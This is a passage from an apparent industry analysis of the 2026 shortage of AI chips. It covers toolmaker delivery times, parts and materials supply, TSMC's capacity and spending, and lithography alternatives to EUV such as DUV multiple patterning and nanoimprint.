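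Both companies have been delivering far more equipment. Lam's sales in the September quarter were 54% higher than a year earlier. Applied's chip-tool sales rose 64%, to $8.0 billion, in the quarter ending in October (Wheatley, 2026, *Applied Materials posts impressive 53% jump in revenue as it beats expectations*).

Higher prices probably explain only a small part of this growth. Applied's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose by 2.5 percentage points to 50.6%. If its cost per machine had stayed the same, a price increase of about 5% would have produced that rise. Applied's costs have also risen, so its prices may have gone up by more than 5%.

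In August Applied Materials was hiring and training staff so it could double its quarterly output of tools by 2028, according to its *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It had already nearly doubled its manufacturing space over several years and had just opened a plant in Singapore. ASML is studying how to make about 70% more low-NA EUV machines in 2028 than in 2026. Applied has an easier task because it makes many kinds of tool and doesn't depend on one company's mirrors for all of them.

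Applied Materials' largest customers now provide forecasts for the next eight quarters, and some talks extend to 2030. Customers can still change their plans because these forecasts don't commit them to buy. But StatementDog's *應用材料 (AMAT) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* mentions orders with longer lead times and fees for cancelling or speeding up deliveries. These fees make it more expensive to order tools as a precaution and reduce the risk that Applied expands to meet demand that doesn't materialize.

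The toolmakers put much of the blame on buildings. In January, Lam said a lack of cleanroom space was holding back spending. By August, Applied's customers had found ways to fit in more tools than they had expected. In November, Applied's finance chief, Brice Hill, still called cleanroom space a limiting factor, although the company was tracking more than 20 new fabs and line expansions for 2027, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Applied Materials Says Chip Demand Remains “Much Higher Than Supply”*.

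Toolmakers have an interest in this explanation, and TSMC's C.C. Wei blamed late tools instead. But Applied is selling smaller machines, which suggests the lack of space is real. Its new epitaxy tool for DRAM takes up 20% less cleanroom floor than earlier models, so 25% more fit in the same area.

### How long deliveries take

Applied gave no delivery times in its prepared remarks in August, so the estimates in months come from press reports. ijiwei reports a worldwide delivery time of 12 months for etching and deposition tools, without separate figures for Lam, Applied and Tokyo Electron. The estimate doesn't cover KLA's inspection tools.

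Smaller toolmakers have also fallen behind. An article on the investment site iTiger reports that waits for some tools at a South Korean supplier to TSMC and Micron rose from three or four months to six to eight months. At another Korean company, some tools reportedly take more than a year. The article names neither company, so its figures are hard to check. It quotes an industry insider who says toolmakers that failed to expand early keep delivering late.

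Waits were longer in the previous shortage. The average wait was three to four months before the pandemic and 10 to 12 months in 2021, according to SemiMedia. In April 2022 DIGITIMES reported waits of more than 18 months, and Tom's Hardware's *Up to 18 Month Delay for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* covered a similar report by Nikkei Asia. Some of KLA's customers faced waits of more than 20 months.

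A 12-month wait for tools need not delay a new fab. According to Exyte, construction takes 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States, so a chipmaker can order most tools after breaking ground and still have them when the cleanroom is ready. Archer says Lam can see demand about two years ahead once construction starts. With the longer waits of 2022, a Taiwanese fab would have had to order tools at least five months before construction began.

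The wait for tools matters more when a company already has the floor space. A chipmaker that decides to convert an old line, or to fill an empty cleanroom sooner than planned, has no construction period during which its tools can be made and delivered. TSMC and the memory makers did both in 2026.

Chipmakers also appear to order lithography machines before other tools. Spending at leading-edge logic fabs leaned towards lithography in 2025, and Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) took this as a sign that orders for other tools would follow in 2026. They did, and much of the surge reached the other toolmakers within a single year.

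### Parts inside the machines

An etching tool etches wafers in a vacuum chamber. Pumps empty the chamber, valves seal it, and a ceramic plate holds the wafer flat with static electricity. A power supply feeds in the radio waves that create the plasma, and flow controllers measure out the gases. Inspection tools need precise lenses, lasers and light sensors.

Specialised companies make many of these parts. Edwards and Ebara are large suppliers of vacuum pumps, and the Swiss company VAT leads in vacuum valves. NGK and Kyocera make ceramic parts, while Advanced Energy and MKS make power supplies. A toolmaker often designs its machine around one supplier's part, so it can't always switch to another supplier for that machine, even when several exist.

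In October Lam warned that shortages of some components, as well as cleanroom space, could keep the industry from meeting demand. EconoTimes, which reported the warning, doesn't name the components. Even if each part has a 99.9% chance of arriving on time, a machine with 1,000 parts has only a 37% chance of getting them all on time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Toolmakers hold stocks of parts to avoid such delays.

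But keeping stocks of parts makes sudden growth harder for the parts makers. Suppose a toolmaker builds 100 machines a month and keeps two months of valves in stock, or 200 valves at one per machine. It then raises output to 150 machines a month and wants 300 valves in stock. To build up that stock in four months, it has to order 175 valves a month, so a 50% increase in machine output leads to a 75% increase in valve orders. When the stock is full, orders fall back to 150 a month. A valve maker that built a factory for the peak would have too much capacity within months.

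### Chemicals, masks and gases

A few Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm, make most of the world's advanced photoresist. Each layer on a wafer takes only a little resist, so a small plant can serve many fabs, but the resist has to be almost perfectly pure and consistent. In early 2019, a bad batch ruined wafers at a TSMC fab in Tainan and cost the company about $550 million in sales that quarter. Most resists keep for only months, so fabs can't hold large reserves.

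EUV masks start as blanks, which are glass plates with the same kind of reflective coating as an EUV machine's mirrors. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, dominate production. A tiny flaw under the pattern can print on every wafer, so makers have to reject many blanks. Chipmakers have depended on one company, Lasertec, for machines that inspect finished masks with EUV light.

Fabs use fluorine gases to etch films and clean chambers, and neon in the lasers of DUV machines. Before 2022, Ukraine purified roughly half of the neon that chipmakers used. The country's two main producers stopped work after Russia invaded, and prices rose sharply, but chipmakers kept their fabs running by drawing on stocks, buying from other suppliers and recycling gas.

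Helium carries heat away from the back of the wafer in etching tools. It conducts heat well and doesn't react with anything, so it is hard to replace. Producers extract it from natural gas, mostly in the United States and Qatar, and can't quickly increase output when the price rises. Liquid helium also slowly boils off, which limits storage. In 2017 Qatar briefly shut its helium plants when neighbouring countries closed their borders with Qatar.

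A breakdown at one gas plant can stop a fab even when the world has plenty of gas. TSMC's Arizona fab had to scrap wafers in 2025 after an outage at Linde's plant interrupted the fab's gas supply. The 2026 shortage of glass cloth affects packaging substrates but doesn't slow wafer production.

### Why a fab can't simply change supplier

Before a fab uses a new photoresist, engineers analyse samples and print test patterns. They then process some wafers with the new resist and others with the old one, and compare the finished dies. They repeat the trial with another batch of the new resist to check that the supplier's product is consistent. Finally, they run chips at high temperature for about 1,000 hours to look for early failures, and important customers may have to approve the change.

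Requalification takes about 10 to 13 months if the first tests take two months, each of two full trials takes 14 to 20 weeks, and the heat test takes six weeks. Engineers can shorten this by giving the trial wafers priority or overlapping the two trials. A problem in either trial can add months. A new resist may also print slightly wider or narrower lines, in which case the fab needs new masks.

The ratings below are rough judgements. They assume that the second supplier already sells a suitable product and has some to spare.

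| Item | Replaceable within a year? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum pumps | Usually | They sit outside the chamber, and engineers can measure their performance directly |
| Neon, nitrogen and helium | Usually | Purity tests show whether the gas is good enough |
| Cleaning tools for less critical steps | Often | Short trials reveal most problems |
| Ceramic parts inside the chamber | Seldom | Plasma wears them down, and the particles can fall on wafers |
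| Etching and deposition tools for transistors | Seldom | New settings need full-length trials |
| EUV photoresist | Only if the fab has already tested it | A change affects line widths and defects |
| EUV mask blanks | Only if the fab already uses both main makers | Few companies can make them with so few flaws |

Fabs can prepare by qualifying a second supplier before they need one. Qualification takes engineers' time and trial wafers, both of which are scarce during a ramp, and fabs have to repeat it for each new node.

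Chinese toolmakers deliver faster, but that can be of little help to chipmakers. TrendForce cites waits of about nine months for etching tools from AMEC and ten for deposition tools from Piotech, against 12 months worldwide. A chipmaker that switched to AMEC would receive its machines about three months sooner, but one full-length trial at an advanced node takes longer than that. Chinese suppliers also met only about 23% of demand in their own country, partly because they can't yet make every kind of tool.

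## Which step limits output now, and why has money not removed the limit?

In late 2026, several steps limit the supply of AI chips at once. TSMC blames its wafer shortage on a lack of tools, memory makers lack cleanrooms, and packaging capacity still falls short of demand. These companies have enough money, but chipmakers and their suppliers waited until they were fairly sure that demand would last before ordering buildings and machines, which take one to three years to build or deliver.

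### How the limit moved from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 packaging limited output, because TSMC could make more dies for Nvidia's H100 than it could package. According to Patel's March interview, the main limit was electricity and data centres by 2025, and it moved back to the chips in 2026. This chronology is rough. It rests mainly on one interview, and some buyers were already reserving gas turbines in 2023 because they expected a power shortage.

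Money eased the power shortage fairly well because buyers had many substitutes. Only three companies make the most efficient large gas turbines, but Patel's firm tracks 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment. Data-centre owners have also turned to ship engines, fuel cells and batteries. These substitutes often cost more, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Patel estimates that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of an H100 from $1.40 an hour to about $1.50. Most data centres also take less than a year to build, and Amazon has finished some in eight months, while a fab takes two to three years.

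Power and data centres still cause delays. In March, Patel named Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the companies with late data centres, but he no longer considered these delays the main obstacle.

Until 2025, AI companies could also grow by taking over capacity that chipmakers had built for phones and PCs. Apple used most of TSMC's 3 nm wafers that year. By March 2026, Nvidia was the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. AI still seems able to take more capacity from other products, although Patel argued at the time that it could take hardly any more. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, and Patel himself expects falling phone sales to free more memory. But late buyers already get little. When Google asked TSMC for more capacity towards the end of 2025, it could offer perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026.

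### Who blames what

The companies disagree about what limits them now, and most of them blame someone else.

| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Limit named | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis | March | Cleanrooms in 2026 and 2027, EUV machines from 2028 or 2029 | Sells data on fabs and tools |
| C.C. Wei, TSMC | June | Tools, among many other things | Has to explain shortages to customers |
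| Cliff Hou, TSMC | September | Construction workers, then tools | Same as Wei |
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML | October | EUV machines in 2027 and 2028 | Gains from early orders, but risks angering customers |
| Brice Hill, Applied Materials | November | Cleanroom space | Sells tools, so gains if buildings get the blame |
| C.C. Wei, TSMC | December | Tools | Wants customers to press the toolmakers instead |

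Wei made the remarks on 4 December, at the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab. According to TechSpot, he told customers that he had no more wafers to share and joked that TSMC had invited its toolmakers "because they did not give us enough tools". He pointed out executives from ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research and told customers to remember their faces. He ended with a serious complaint that suppliers kept delivering too little as TSMC expanded.

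TechSpot concludes that construction speed is no longer the issue. But three months earlier, Wei's colleague Hou called the shortage of construction workers the biggest constraint and pressure on tool deliveries the second, according to *台积电历史性扩张* (马兰, 2026). Both can be right about different years, because tools that arrive now add wafers in 2027, while builders at work now determine how much cleanroom space TSMC will have in 2028.

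Wei's account also leaves out how quickly TSMC's own requests grew. By July 2026, TSMC's regular forecast of how many tools it will need was 1.9 times what it had been in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months*. (That article puts the forecast at 1.5 times the December level by the end of the first quarter, while 박 (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, gives 1.25 times.) If the toolmakers had prepared to deliver 50% more than TSMC asked for in December, they would still have been about a fifth short of its July forecast. Since many tools take a year to arrive, part of the shortage comes from TSMC underestimating demand.

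ASML had described the situation differently in July, when Fouquet said its higher output had allowed it to meet customers' requests for additional machines, as LaPedus reported. By October he expected demand to exceed ASML's plans for the next two years. Wei said in June that toolmakers blamed their own suppliers for late deliveries, citing missing components, according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026).

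TSMC also benefits from talk of scarcity, because customers who expect wafers to stay scarce are more likely to order early and accept its terms. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that supply chain sources thought the company used its October results call to assert its bargaining power more openly than before.

### Evidence that could settle it

Idle capacity would be the best evidence of which step limits output. If cleanrooms are the limit, toolmakers should have finished machines that customers have no room for. If tools are the limit, finished cleanrooms should stand empty. If only EUV machines are short, they should run constantly while the fab's other tools have spare time. A memory shortage should leave logic dies in storage, and a power shortage should leave finished AI chips in warehouses.

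Companies rarely publish such information, and the known cases are ambiguous. TSMC's second Arizona fab had no production tools for about a year and a half after builders finished the structure. A shortage of tools could explain the delay, but for most of that time TSMC planned to start production there in 2028, so it may not have wanted the tools any sooner.

The evidence of a cleanroom shortage is stronger for memory chips. Samsung's memory lines are full, most new memory fabs won't be ready for tools before 2027, and Micron bought another company's site in Taiwan to get a building sooner.

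There is also some evidence against a large stockpile of unsold chips. TSMC's inventory fell from 87 to 82 days' worth in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because it shipped more wafers, according to 张. If its packaging lines or its customers had fallen far behind, inventory would probably have risen. However, the figure covers all of TSMC's products and excludes chips that customers have already received.

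TSMC sent staff to check the construction and power supply of data centres in the United States, and reported that cloud companies were well prepared. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but it would also lose a great deal by building fabs for customers who can't power their chips.

Prices are weak evidence of which step limits output. Memory prices roughly tripled in nine months, while TSMC and ASML raised theirs far less. That doesn't prove that memory is the tightest step, because memory makers charge as much as buyers will pay, and TSMC and ASML usually don't. Patel knew of AI companies that had agreed to rent H100s for two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour, although newer chips were much faster and the going rate in 2024 was about $2. These rents show that computing is scarce, but they also cover a data centre and electricity, so they would rise if chips, data centres or electricity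 were short.

Queues can mislead too, since buyers who fear a shortage order more than they need.

Patel's forecast for 2026 has held up well for memory. For logic, tools seem to have become the tighter limit sooner than he expected, at least at TSMC. EUV machines may also start to limit TSMC's output before 2028. TD Cowen estimated in July that TSMC would get fewer of them in 2027 than it wanted, even though ASML now plans to build more than Patel assumed.

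The steps probably have similar capacity, which makes the shortage harder to fix. If the industry had enough logic dies for 100 chips a week, enough memory for 103 and enough packaging for 105, doubling the output of logic dies would add only three chips a week. To raise output by half, the industry would have to expand all three steps, and each depends on different suppliers.

### What TSMC is building and spending

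TSMC is building 18 or 19 plants, 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. In the past it built four or five at a time. The current total includes packaging plants, and 박 describes some of the projects as expansions. If each of the 13 in Taiwan took 35 million hours of work over two years, as a large fab does, they would need about 110,000 builders at once. Packaging plants and expansions need fewer, but the estimate helps explain Hou's worry about workers.

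TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a node once it has reached its target, but it is now adding 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

| Year | TSMC's capital spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | Actual |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | Actual |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion | TSMC's budget, up from $52–56 billion in January |
| 2027 | $75–90 billion | Analysts' forecasts |
| 2028 | $100 billion | TD Cowen's forecast |

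The actual figures come from 马兰 and the January budget from Tom's Hardware. Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend $85 billion in 2027 and UBS expects $90 billion, while the average in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion. TD Cowen, whose forecasts LaPedus reported in July, expects $80 billion. If TD Cowen is right about 2027 and 2028, TSMC will spend about $240 billion in the three years from 2026, compared with roughly $100 billion in the previous three. TSMC has said only that the total will be much higher.

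TSMC's 2026 budget rose by only 15% between January and the summer, while the forecast of tools needed rose by 90%. This is probably because many of the extra tools won't arrive until 2027, when TSMC will pay much of their cost. But even the highest forecast of its 2027 spending is only 45% above the 2026 budget, so analysts may expect some of the tools to arrive after 2027, or may doubt that TSMC will buy them all.

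TSMC could afford to spend more. In the third quarter of 2026 its operations brought in NT$920 billion in cash, more than twice the NT$443 billion it spent on plants and equipment. At the end of September it held cash and securities worth about $126 billion, enough for two years of investment at the 2026 rate.

This expansion is much faster than TSMC's past growth. Its total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). At 7% a year, capacity doubles in about ten years. Capacity at the advanced nodes has grown much faster than the total, but most of TSMC's suppliers had planned for the company to grow moderately.

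### Why suppliers expanded late

Chipmakers and toolmakers remember earlier booms. Memory makers have no spare cleanrooms now mainly because they stopped building after their losses in 2023.

A fab or a lithography machine also lasts far longer than most booms, so orders for new equipment swing much more than demand for chips. For example, a chipmaker with 100 machines that needs 30% more capacity will buy 30. If its demand grows by only 10% the next year, it will buy 13. Chip sales are still rising, but orders for machines have fallen by more than half. A toolmaker that built a factory to deliver 30 machines a year now has too much capacity, and so do its suppliers.

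Suppliers also plan for less demand than their customers forecast. Patel says AI companies know they need a certain amount of computing, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and companies further down the chain plan for less again, in some cases only half. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and Zeiss each cut the forecast they receive by 10%, Zeiss prepares to make 66% of the mirrors that the AI companies' plans require.

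Suppliers discount customers' forecasts to protect themselves from customers who order too much. Patel more or less calls this short-sighted, but a supplier that believed every forecast in a shortage would go bankrupt in the next slump. Chipmakers also take more risk than AI companies. If AI demand collapses, an AI company can stop ordering chips, while the chipmaker still owns the fab. The chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, said in September that companies throughout the supply chain worry about whether they will earn back their spending on expansion.

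A shortage usually pushes prices up until some buyers give up and sellers expand, but TSMC and ASML have kept their prices below what AI companies would pay. According to Patel, ASML has never raised the price of its machines by more than their capabilities improved. Neither company sells cheaply, and TSMC kept 66% of its revenue after production costs in the third quarter. They probably hold back because they deal with the same few customers for decades, and a customer who feels exploited has a reason to help a rival.

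Low prices for EUV machines weaken the signal to expand production. Patel suggests that an investor could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten machines in two years, then sell that right to a chipmaker at a profit, though he doubts ASML would agree. The trade would show ASML and Zeiss how much buyers are willing to pay, but it wouldn't create any machines by itself.

The memory market gives an idea of how much raising prices would have helped. Memory prices rose very steeply, and makers responded by bringing several fabs forward, but most of those fabs still won't produce much before 2028. If TSMC and ASML had charged far more in 2024, suppliers might have started expanding earlier, and supply in 2026 and 2027 would be larger. Charging more now would mostly change who gets the wafers for the next two years.

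Economists usually represent this with adjustment costs, which make investment more expensive the faster it grows. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, includes them. If the extra cost rises with the square of the growth rate, it is four times as high when expanding by 40% a year as when expanding by 20%. This fits chip factories well, because a company in a hurry pays for night shifts, inexperienced crews and priority deliveries, and each saves less time than the one before. But a smooth cost curve understates the problem in the short run. Zeiss needs more than 12 months to make the optics for one EUV machine, so a buyer cannot get an extra set next month at any price.

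### Down payments and binding orders

Suppliers are more willing to expand if the customer bears some of the risk, most simply by placing an order it can't cancel. Nvidia secured most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity largely by placing such orders well before Google and Amazon did, and perhaps by paying deposits as well. In March, Patel put Nvidia's long-term contracts at $90 billion and said the company was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers.

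Suppose a memory maker is considering a fab that costs $20 billion and would be worth only $8 billion if demand collapsed, so building it puts $12 billion at risk. A non-refundable deposit of $5 billion cuts that to $7 billion. The memory maker can then justify building even if it considers a collapse fairly likely.

These agreements have become more common in 2026. Applied Materials charges fees for cancelling orders, memory makers are signing long-term contracts, and some of ASML's customers want to order for 2029 and 2030. The agreements should lead to more capacity towards the end of the decade, but until then they mainly determine who gets the existing supply.

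A binding order also does little to protect a supplier if the buyer cannot pay. In the second half of 2025, investors doubted that OpenAI could pay for the computing it had ordered, and for about four months suppliers refused to sign new deals with it, according to Patel. They changed their minds after OpenAI raised $110 billion.

### The fall in AI shares

That episode is a reason to take the next fall in share prices seriously. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Investors worried about rising interest rates, the returns on AI spending and calls to slow down AI development.

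TSMC announced its results on 15 October, the day shares of Samsung, SK Hynix and Tokyo Electron fell sharply. It said it saw no sign of a slowdown and expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, 박 reported. In June Wei had still hoped the industry would find a balance, because companies did not want "to suffer the pain for a third consecutive year". TSMC also announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan. It raised its 2026 sales growth forecast to 44% and kept its spending budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

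The company broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab in December, after the worst of the fall. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that the multi-year project will create more than 40,000 construction jobs. Applied Materials was still tracking more than 20 new fabs and line expansions for 2027 when it reported results in November.

The fall had not visibly changed the main suppliers' plans by early December, but this is only weak evidence that it won't. Breaking ground on a fab commits TSMC to little, because it can still postpone the tools, which cost several times as much as the building. A budget for 2027 would show much more clearly whether TSMC has become cautious, but in October it declined to give one. TSMC can also pay for its fabs with its own cash, whereas some of the AI companies at the other end of the supply chain depend on investors.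 If those companies struggle to raise money, TSMC will notice it first in their orders.

### Why the largest training runs can still grow

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chip production is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing until 2030. This is consistent with the shortage, because Wei, Fouquet and Patel are talking about the total supply of chips, while the report's judgement is about the few companies that train the largest models.

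A company doesn't have to buy all the chips for a run of 4 to 16 gigawatts in one year, because it can combine chips bought over several years. It can also use them for other work after the training. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide in 2031. A company with 10% of that, the low end of the range in the Safety Report, would have 37 gigawatts. Even if the world total were only 160 gigawatts, 10% would be 16 gigawatts, enough for the largest run forecast in the report.

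The low end of the range is already close. Patel expected Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026 and OpenAI slightly more. But most of this computing is used to serve customers. Patel estimated that Anthropic would need four additional gigawatts in 2026 to keep up with its growing sales, and he blamed a lack of computing for the poor reliability of its service early in the year.

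The shortage therefore affects smaller developers, research experiments and everyday users first. It could still affect the largest training runs by making them more expensive. Patel puts the rent for a gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At that price, a four-month run on 10 gigawatts would use $33 billion to $43 billion worth of computing, or twice that if the shortage doubled the rent. The chips for such a run would exist, but the company would have to persuade its investors that training a new model was worth more than renting the chips out or using them to serve paying customers.

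## Can advanced chips be made without more EUV machines?

Chipmakers can make 7 nm-class chips with DUV machines alone, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, already does so for Huawei. No other way around EUV is likely to add many AI chips before 2030.

Announcements of rival technologies can be hard to compare. Some companies have built only a light source, which can't print without a scanner, the part of a lithography machine that holds the optics, mask and wafer. Others have built a whole machine but printed only test patterns, often a single layer of lines. A working AI chip needs about 70 aligned layers with almost no defects.

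### How DUV prints lines beyond its limit

The best DUV machines can't print lines closer than about 72 nm from centre to centre in one exposure. For finer patterns, chipmakers use multiple patterning, which builds up one layer in several rounds.

The simplest method splits the pattern between two masks. The fab prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer with fresh resist and prints the lines in between. If the second exposure lands 3 nm to one side, gaps that should all be 18 nm wide become 15 and 21 nm.

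Self-aligned double patterning avoids this error by printing the lines only once, at twice the final spacing. The fab etches them into a temporary material and coats them evenly with a thin film. An etching tool then cuts straight down, which removes the film everywhere except on the sides of the lines. The fab dissolves the temporary lines but leaves the two strips of film beside each one, doubling the number of lines. Repeating the process on these strips, called quadruple patterning, doubles the number again. The method makes only long parallel lines, so the fab needs further exposures to cut them where a wire should end.

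*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes with its newest process, N+3. The closest wires are 32.5 nm apart and show signs of quadruple patterning. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are consistent with double patterning. SMIC appears to make the transistors' fins by printing lines 128 nm apart and doubling the number of lines twice, which gives a spacing of 32 nm.

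heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that SMIC now apparently exposes some layers up to four times. Suppose a fab replaces 20 EUV passes with three DUV exposures each, which adds 40 exposures per wafer. At 1.4 to 2 days per exposure and the steps that go with it, the wafer spends 8 to 11 more weeks in the fab. If each extra round spoils 0.5% of the dies, the fab loses another 18% of them. It also needs more etching, deposition and cleaning tools, and cleanroom space for them.

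The DUV machines are a smaller problem. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives the speed of ASML's best DUV machine as 330 wafers an hour. Running at that speed 90% of the time, one machine can make 2.6 million exposures a year. A gigawatt of Rubin chips uses 55,000 wafers at 3 nm. Exposing each of them 60 times in a year would take 1.3 machines, or about four if they ran at a third of their rated speed.

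### What SMIC's chips show

SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, 5% more than TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses some EUV. DUV can therefore match the density of an early EUV process, but Huawei's chip is still far behind current phone processors. Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design rather than from SMIC's process.

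SMIC has not published a yield for N+3. Tom's Hardware reported that a TechInsights analyst expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tightly spaced wires. The Kirin 9030 measures only about 1.4 square centimetres, so SMIC can sell it at defect rates that would rule out a large AI processor. At 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre, half of all dies of that size work. Only 2% of 8-square-centimetre dies would work, or 17% if they had spare blocks.

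Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC's next generation could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, 138 million transistors per square millimetre. At least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning. They consider each change plausible on its own, but expect the combination to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error than the last step did. The generation after that could reach about 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, but at a much higher cost than with EUV.

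Huawei also plans to split a block of logic between stacked dies, which shortens the wires. It calculates density per package, so the transistors in two stacked dies are counted over the area of one. By that measure it aims for 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that AMD's MI450X, an AI processor planned for 2026, already reaches 460 million when counted the same way. Stacking doesn't reduce the number of wafers needed, because the fab still has to make every die in the stack.

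### Could 7 nm fabs supply useful AI chips?

TSMC also has 7 nm lines, which need no new lithography technology. In the March interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dylan Patel why AI companies couldn't go back to them. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, while the B100, made on a 4 nm process, performs a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that roughly threefold gain comes from better design, which Nvidia could repeat on 7 nm. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that TSMC had about as much 7 nm capacity as 3 nm capacity, around 150,000 wafers a month. He argued that even if each wafer did half as much work, the old lines might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

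Dylan Patel replied that arithmetic per chip is the wrong measure. Newer processors are built for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, so a comparison at 16 bits understates their lead. A new 7 nm design could use the shorter numbers too, but data would still move slowly between chips. If each chip does a third as much work, a large model needs about three times as many chips, and more of its data has to move between them. As evidence, he cites a twentyfold performance gap between Hopper and Blackwell, which is far larger than the difference in their arithmetic would suggest.

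Dwarkesh Patel then asked why chipmakers couldn't put more of the old dies into one package, where the links are faster. Dylan Patel agreed they could, and said Huawei does this with its Ascend processors. But larger packages run into limits on cooling and memory. Tesla's Dojo joined 25 chips in a wafer-sized module but had no room for HBM. Chipmakers can also use the same packaging for 3 nm dies, so 7 nm chips would stay behind.

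Dylan Patel is right that counting calculations makes old nodes look better than they are. But Hopper and Blackwell are made on the same node, so the gap between them slightly supports Dwarkesh Patel's case by showing how much design and networking can achieve without a new process. The density figures also roughly support Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of half the work per wafer. N+3 is 38% less dense than Intel's 18A, so the same circuit takes about 1.6 times the area. In a severe shortage, the choice may be between a 7 nm chip and no chip, and Dylan Patel himself agreed that companies might become desperate enough to accept the extra power use and cost.

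But the estimate of 50 to 100 gigawatts is probably too high. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, 150,000 wafers a month would supply about 33 gigawatts a year, and those chips would do much less computing than 33 gigawatts of Rubin chips. TSMC would also have to take the lines away from their current customers.

Each 7 nm processor would also need HBM and advanced packaging, both of which are in short supply in 2026. As long as TSMC can get EUV machines, it gains more by converting a 7 nm line to 3 nm, as it is doing at Fab 15B, than by keeping it at 7 nm. Older nodes become attractive only if EUV machines run short while memory and packaging are plentiful. Even then, DRAM for AI chips would still use EUV, and memory accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips.

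### China's own DUV machines

SMIC made its 7 nm-class chips largely with DUV machines from ASML, and export controls limit how many more it can buy. In July 2026, reports emerged that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, had begun producing Chinese immersion DUV machines, which use water between the lens and the wafer. Tom's Hardware reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with roughly 130 a year from ASML. The first machines go to chipmakers for testing. Late deliveries of parts have limited output, and many important parts still come from Japan.

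China's DUV machines can reportedly make 7 nm chips with multiple patterning, but nobody has published their speed or accuracy. The investment bank UBS expects high-volume production within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published a month before the July reports, gives a date of around 2035 for a harder milestone, large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips. The machines could sell well for making 28 nm chips long before then. Dylan Patel thought China might make about 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, but called this "a shot in the dark".

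Success would give China more AI chips. It would do little for TSMC and its customers, who can already buy DUV machines from ASML.

### Nanoimprint

Nanoimprint lithography works like a stamp. The machine places tiny drops of liquid resist on the wafer and presses a patterned mould into them. Ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the machine then peels the mould away. The mould's pattern, not the wavelength of the light, determines how small the features can be, so the machine needs no EUV source or large mirrors.

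Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine in October 2023. It prints lines 14 nm wide, close to what a low-NA EUV machine can do, and Canon considers this good enough for the 5 nm node. Canon delivered one to a research institute in Texas in 2024 and hoped at the time to sell 10 to 20 a year within three to five years. The Chinese company Prinano delivered a nanoimprint machine in 2025.

A logic fab needs more than fine lines. A particle trapped under the mould can spoil one field and damage the mould, which then repeats the flaw in every later field. Pressing can also stretch the mould slightly, which makes it harder to align a layer with those below. The features on the mould have to be the same size as those it prints, so a mould maker has to write a 14 nm line at 14 nm. On an EUV mask the same line is 56 nm wide, because the optics shrink it.

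Memory is a more likely first use than AI processors, because memory dies have many spare cells to replace faulty ones. A large AI die is among the hardest products to start with. The Japanese flash memory maker Kioxia has tested the method for years. If DRAM makers adopted it, they would free EUV machines for logic. Even if Canon met its target of 10 to 20 machines a year, they would add little capacity before 2030.

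Another Chinese project aims to avoid EUV by making transistors from films only a few atoms thick. The start-up behind it plans to make 5 nm-class chips this way by 2029, according to CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026). In 2025, researchers at Fudan University made a processor from such films with 5,900 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100.

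### Writing with electron beams

An electron beam can draw lines a few nanometres wide on a wafer without a mask. Mask makers already use such beams, but drawing is slow because the beam has to deliver enough electrons to every spot it exposes.

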